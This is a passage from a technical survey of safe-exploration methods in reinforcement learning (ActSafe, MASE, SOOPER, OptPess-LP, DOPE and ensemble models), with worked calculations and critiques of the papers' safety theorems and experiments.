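- Among the policies that qualify, the agent picks the one whose trajectory could pass through the most uncertain transitions, under the most favourable plausible model.

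The new data shrink the set of plausible models, which lowers the pessimistic costs and allows more policies. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and maximises reward.

In the theory, a new policy can join the set only if it is similar enough to one already there, a requirement much like SafeMDP's use of a Lipschitz constant. The practical version checks the new policy's own pessimistic cost. This is safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models, because the true cost then can't exceed the pessimistic cost. As and colleagues justify the practical version by saying that its set is contained in the theoretical one, but that need not be true, since a policy can pass the cost check without being similar to any earlier policy.

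The theorem assumes that the dynamics have an RKHS norm bounded by a known constant B, that the dynamics and the cost function are Lipschitz, and that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance. It also assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, so the agent has to learn only the dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, although the actual cost of a single run can exceed it.

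After enough episodes, the policy with the highest pessimistic return is also within ε of the best that the agent could reach by expanding its initial set a given number of times. The error in a policy's estimated cost is proportional to T³/√N after N episodes, so N must grow with T⁶/ε² to reduce the error to ε. For T = 50 steps, T⁶ alone is about 16 billion.

The GP experiments used only ten episodes. The agent explored a simulated pendulum, whose speed it had to limit, and a pole balanced on a cart that had to stay near the centre of its track. It then used planning to swing the pendulum or pole upright, without further learning. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring. A version of ActSafe that planned with the mean prediction did incur safety costs, as did OPAX, an exploration method that ignores safety. Both achieved higher rewards than ActSafe afterwards, so ActSafe's caution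 reduced its reward.

In these runs, the program simulated several trajectories, drawing each next state at random from the GP's prediction, and used the worst one instead of computing the true worst case over plausible models. Random errors partly cancel, whereas a wrong model can err in the same direction at every step. If errors add up and the model has a standard deviation of e per step, a plausible model with b = 2 can drift by 100e in 50 steps, but the worst of 20 random trajectories drifts by only about 13e on average. The experiments therefore support using uncertainty in planning, but they don't test the guarantee.

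### Stopping when no safe action is left

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid modelling the dynamics altogether. Their method, MASE, puts a GP on the safety cost of each state and action, and trains a neural-network policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm:

1. In each state, find the actions whose upper cost bound is within the current limit, and let the policy choose among them.
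2. If the next state has no such action, make an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the agent to its starting state.
3. Replace the reward for the move that led there with a penalty of −c/w, where w is the smallest half-width of the cost interval among the actions available in that state.
4. After the episode, update the GP, recalculate the earlier penalties and continue training the policy.

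With c = 1, the penalty is −2 if the half-width is 0.5 and −20 if it is 0.05. The penalty is therefore mild when the interval is wide and better information might have shown the stop to be unnecessary.

The emergency stop replaces the return condition, since an agent that can always stop safely doesn't have to plan a way back. This works for a laboratory robot that someone can reset, but not for a rover in a crater. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can be expensive, and suggest that future agents learn to return by themselves.

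The safety theorem for the GP version also needs a correction. Like the paper by Wachi and Sui, it uses the posterior variance in place of the standard deviation, and it also uses β in place of √β. The printed half-width is therefore the square of the intended one. A half-width of 0.5 would become 0.25, and the agent would accept actions it should reject.

The main experiments used two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot-navigation problems. Each episode had a total safety-cost budget of 20, and MASE used the remaining budget as its limit at each step. MASE never exceeded the budget in either task over five training runs. Three standard algorithms exceeded it repeatedly, and a fourth, Sauté RL, exceeded it in some episodes. MASE's final policy earned less reward than those of the other methods.

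We can learn little about the GP from this result. Each step has a safety cost of at most 1, so MASE allows every action, whatever the GP predicts, until the budget is nearly used up. An agent without a GP would also never exceed the budget if it stopped as soon as less than 1 remained. The GP helps by letting the agent continue past that point if it can find actions that probably have no safety cost.

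MASE made an emergency stop in 154 of 500 episodes with the simpler robot and in 397 of 500 with a simulated car. The car still needed one in 46 of the last 100 episodes, so it had not learned to avoid situations that require stopping.

In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues replaced the emergency stop with a fallback policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or earlier data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 12, the agent may take the action if the estimate is 10, but the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 14.

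SOOPER trains its exploring policy in a simulation that ends whenever the cautious fallback policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid the fallback when it can safely do better. To save computation, SOOPER adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step instead of searching for the worst plausible model. With a discount factor of 0.99, two state coordinates, b = 2 and costs of at most 1, the theorem requires a multiple of 478/σ_w. A model uncertainty of 1 percent of the noise would then add 4.8 to the cost of every step, so an agent that followed the theorem exactly would use the fallback almost all the time until its model was extremely accurate.

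### Counting visits instead of using a kernel

Optimism about reward and pessimism about safety can be based on visit counts instead of a GP. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does this with an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The algorithm averages past observations to estimate the reward, cost and transition probabilities for each state and action. It then adds a multiple of 1/√n to both the reward and the cost, where n is the number of visits. The agent picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic expected cost is within the budget. Until the estimates are good enough, it follows a policy already known to be safe.

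The amount added to the cost is (1 + H|S|)√(Z/n), where H is the number of steps per episode, |S| is the number of states and Z is a logarithmic term. For a six-cell corridor with 10 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the added amount is still 2.9 per step after 10,000 visits, although no step can cost more than 1. The agent would follow the known safe policy in all 10,000 episodes. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP in *DOPE* and also found that it kept choosing the known policy for long periods.

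Their own algorithm, DOPE, is also optimistic about the transitions and uses tighter intervals for them. In tests with 3 states and with a media buffer holding up to 20 packets, it started learning sooner than OptPess-LP, and neither algorithm exceeded its expected-cost limit. But DOPE also begins with the known policy, for a number of episodes proportional to

|S|² |A| H⁴ / (slack)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and the slack is the difference between the budget and the known policy's cost. For the media buffer, this is about 550,000 episodes before constants and logarithmic factors.

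With a kernel, the amount of data the agent needs depends much less on the number of states. Halving the width of the corridor's cells would double their number and make DOPE's initial phase four times as long, but a GP would need few additional readings.

The kernel matters even more when every state must be safe, because visit counts alone can never show that an unvisited state is safe. DOPE and OptPess-LP can still explore because a limit on expected total cost allows a small chance of entering an unsafe state. That chance is acceptable for costs such as radio power or hard braking, the examples Bura and colleagues give, but not when the unsafe state is a crater the vehicle could drive into.

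In return, count-based methods don't need a lengthscale or a norm limit, and a cliff between two neighbouring cells causes them no difficulty.

### Neural-network ensembles and the largest systems

Exact GPs are impractical for the largest problems. ActSafe's image-based experiments used 5 million steps, for which a single covariance matrix would take about 200 terabytes. Sparse approximations reduce the memory, but camera images also have thousands of dimensions, and the distance between two images is a poor measure of whether they show similar situations. For these tasks, As and colleagues train several neural networks to predict what happens next, and use the disagreement among their predictions as the standard deviation.

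This substitution loses several things:

- **Caution far from the data.** Unlike a GP's standard deviation, the disagreement among neural networks need not grow in unexplored regions, especially if the networks have the same design and training data.
- **A calculated interval width.** The formulas for b do not apply to an ensemble. ActSafe adds a multiple of the disagreement to the cost and treats that multiple as a setting to tune.
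- **A usable starting point.** A GP with a suitable prior is cautious before it has any data. As and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee safety with untrained networks, so they allow 200,000 initial steps in which safety violations do not count.

Even a perfect ensemble would have to be large. If five networks were independent draws from the correct posterior, the true cost of a given policy would be higher than all five predictions one time in six. Reducing this to 5 percent would take 19 networks, and more if the bound had to hold for many policies at once.

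Ensembles make much larger problems possible. In Safety Gym tasks with camera input, ActSafe trained a policy with 750,000 parameters. After the initial steps, it violated the safety limit far less than three other algorithms and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. ActSafe also guided a simulated humanoid through a field of poles, using an existing controller for walking. The humanoid hit poles or fell much less often than it did with OPAX, but it still failed sometimes.

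In another experiment, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation, and then the robot's motor or the friction of the floor was changed. Without pessimism and a solver designed to stay within the constraints, the agent did not always remain safe after the change. A real robot faces the same problem when the simulator it was trained in is inaccurate.

Tests on physical systems are still smaller. In S.S. Explorer's hardware test, the arm moved in a plane, one centimetre at a time, and the cans had markers so that their tilt could be measured. Wendl and colleagues also report safe online learning on real hardware with SOOPER. Its theory assumes a known norm bound, but its experiments use neural networks.
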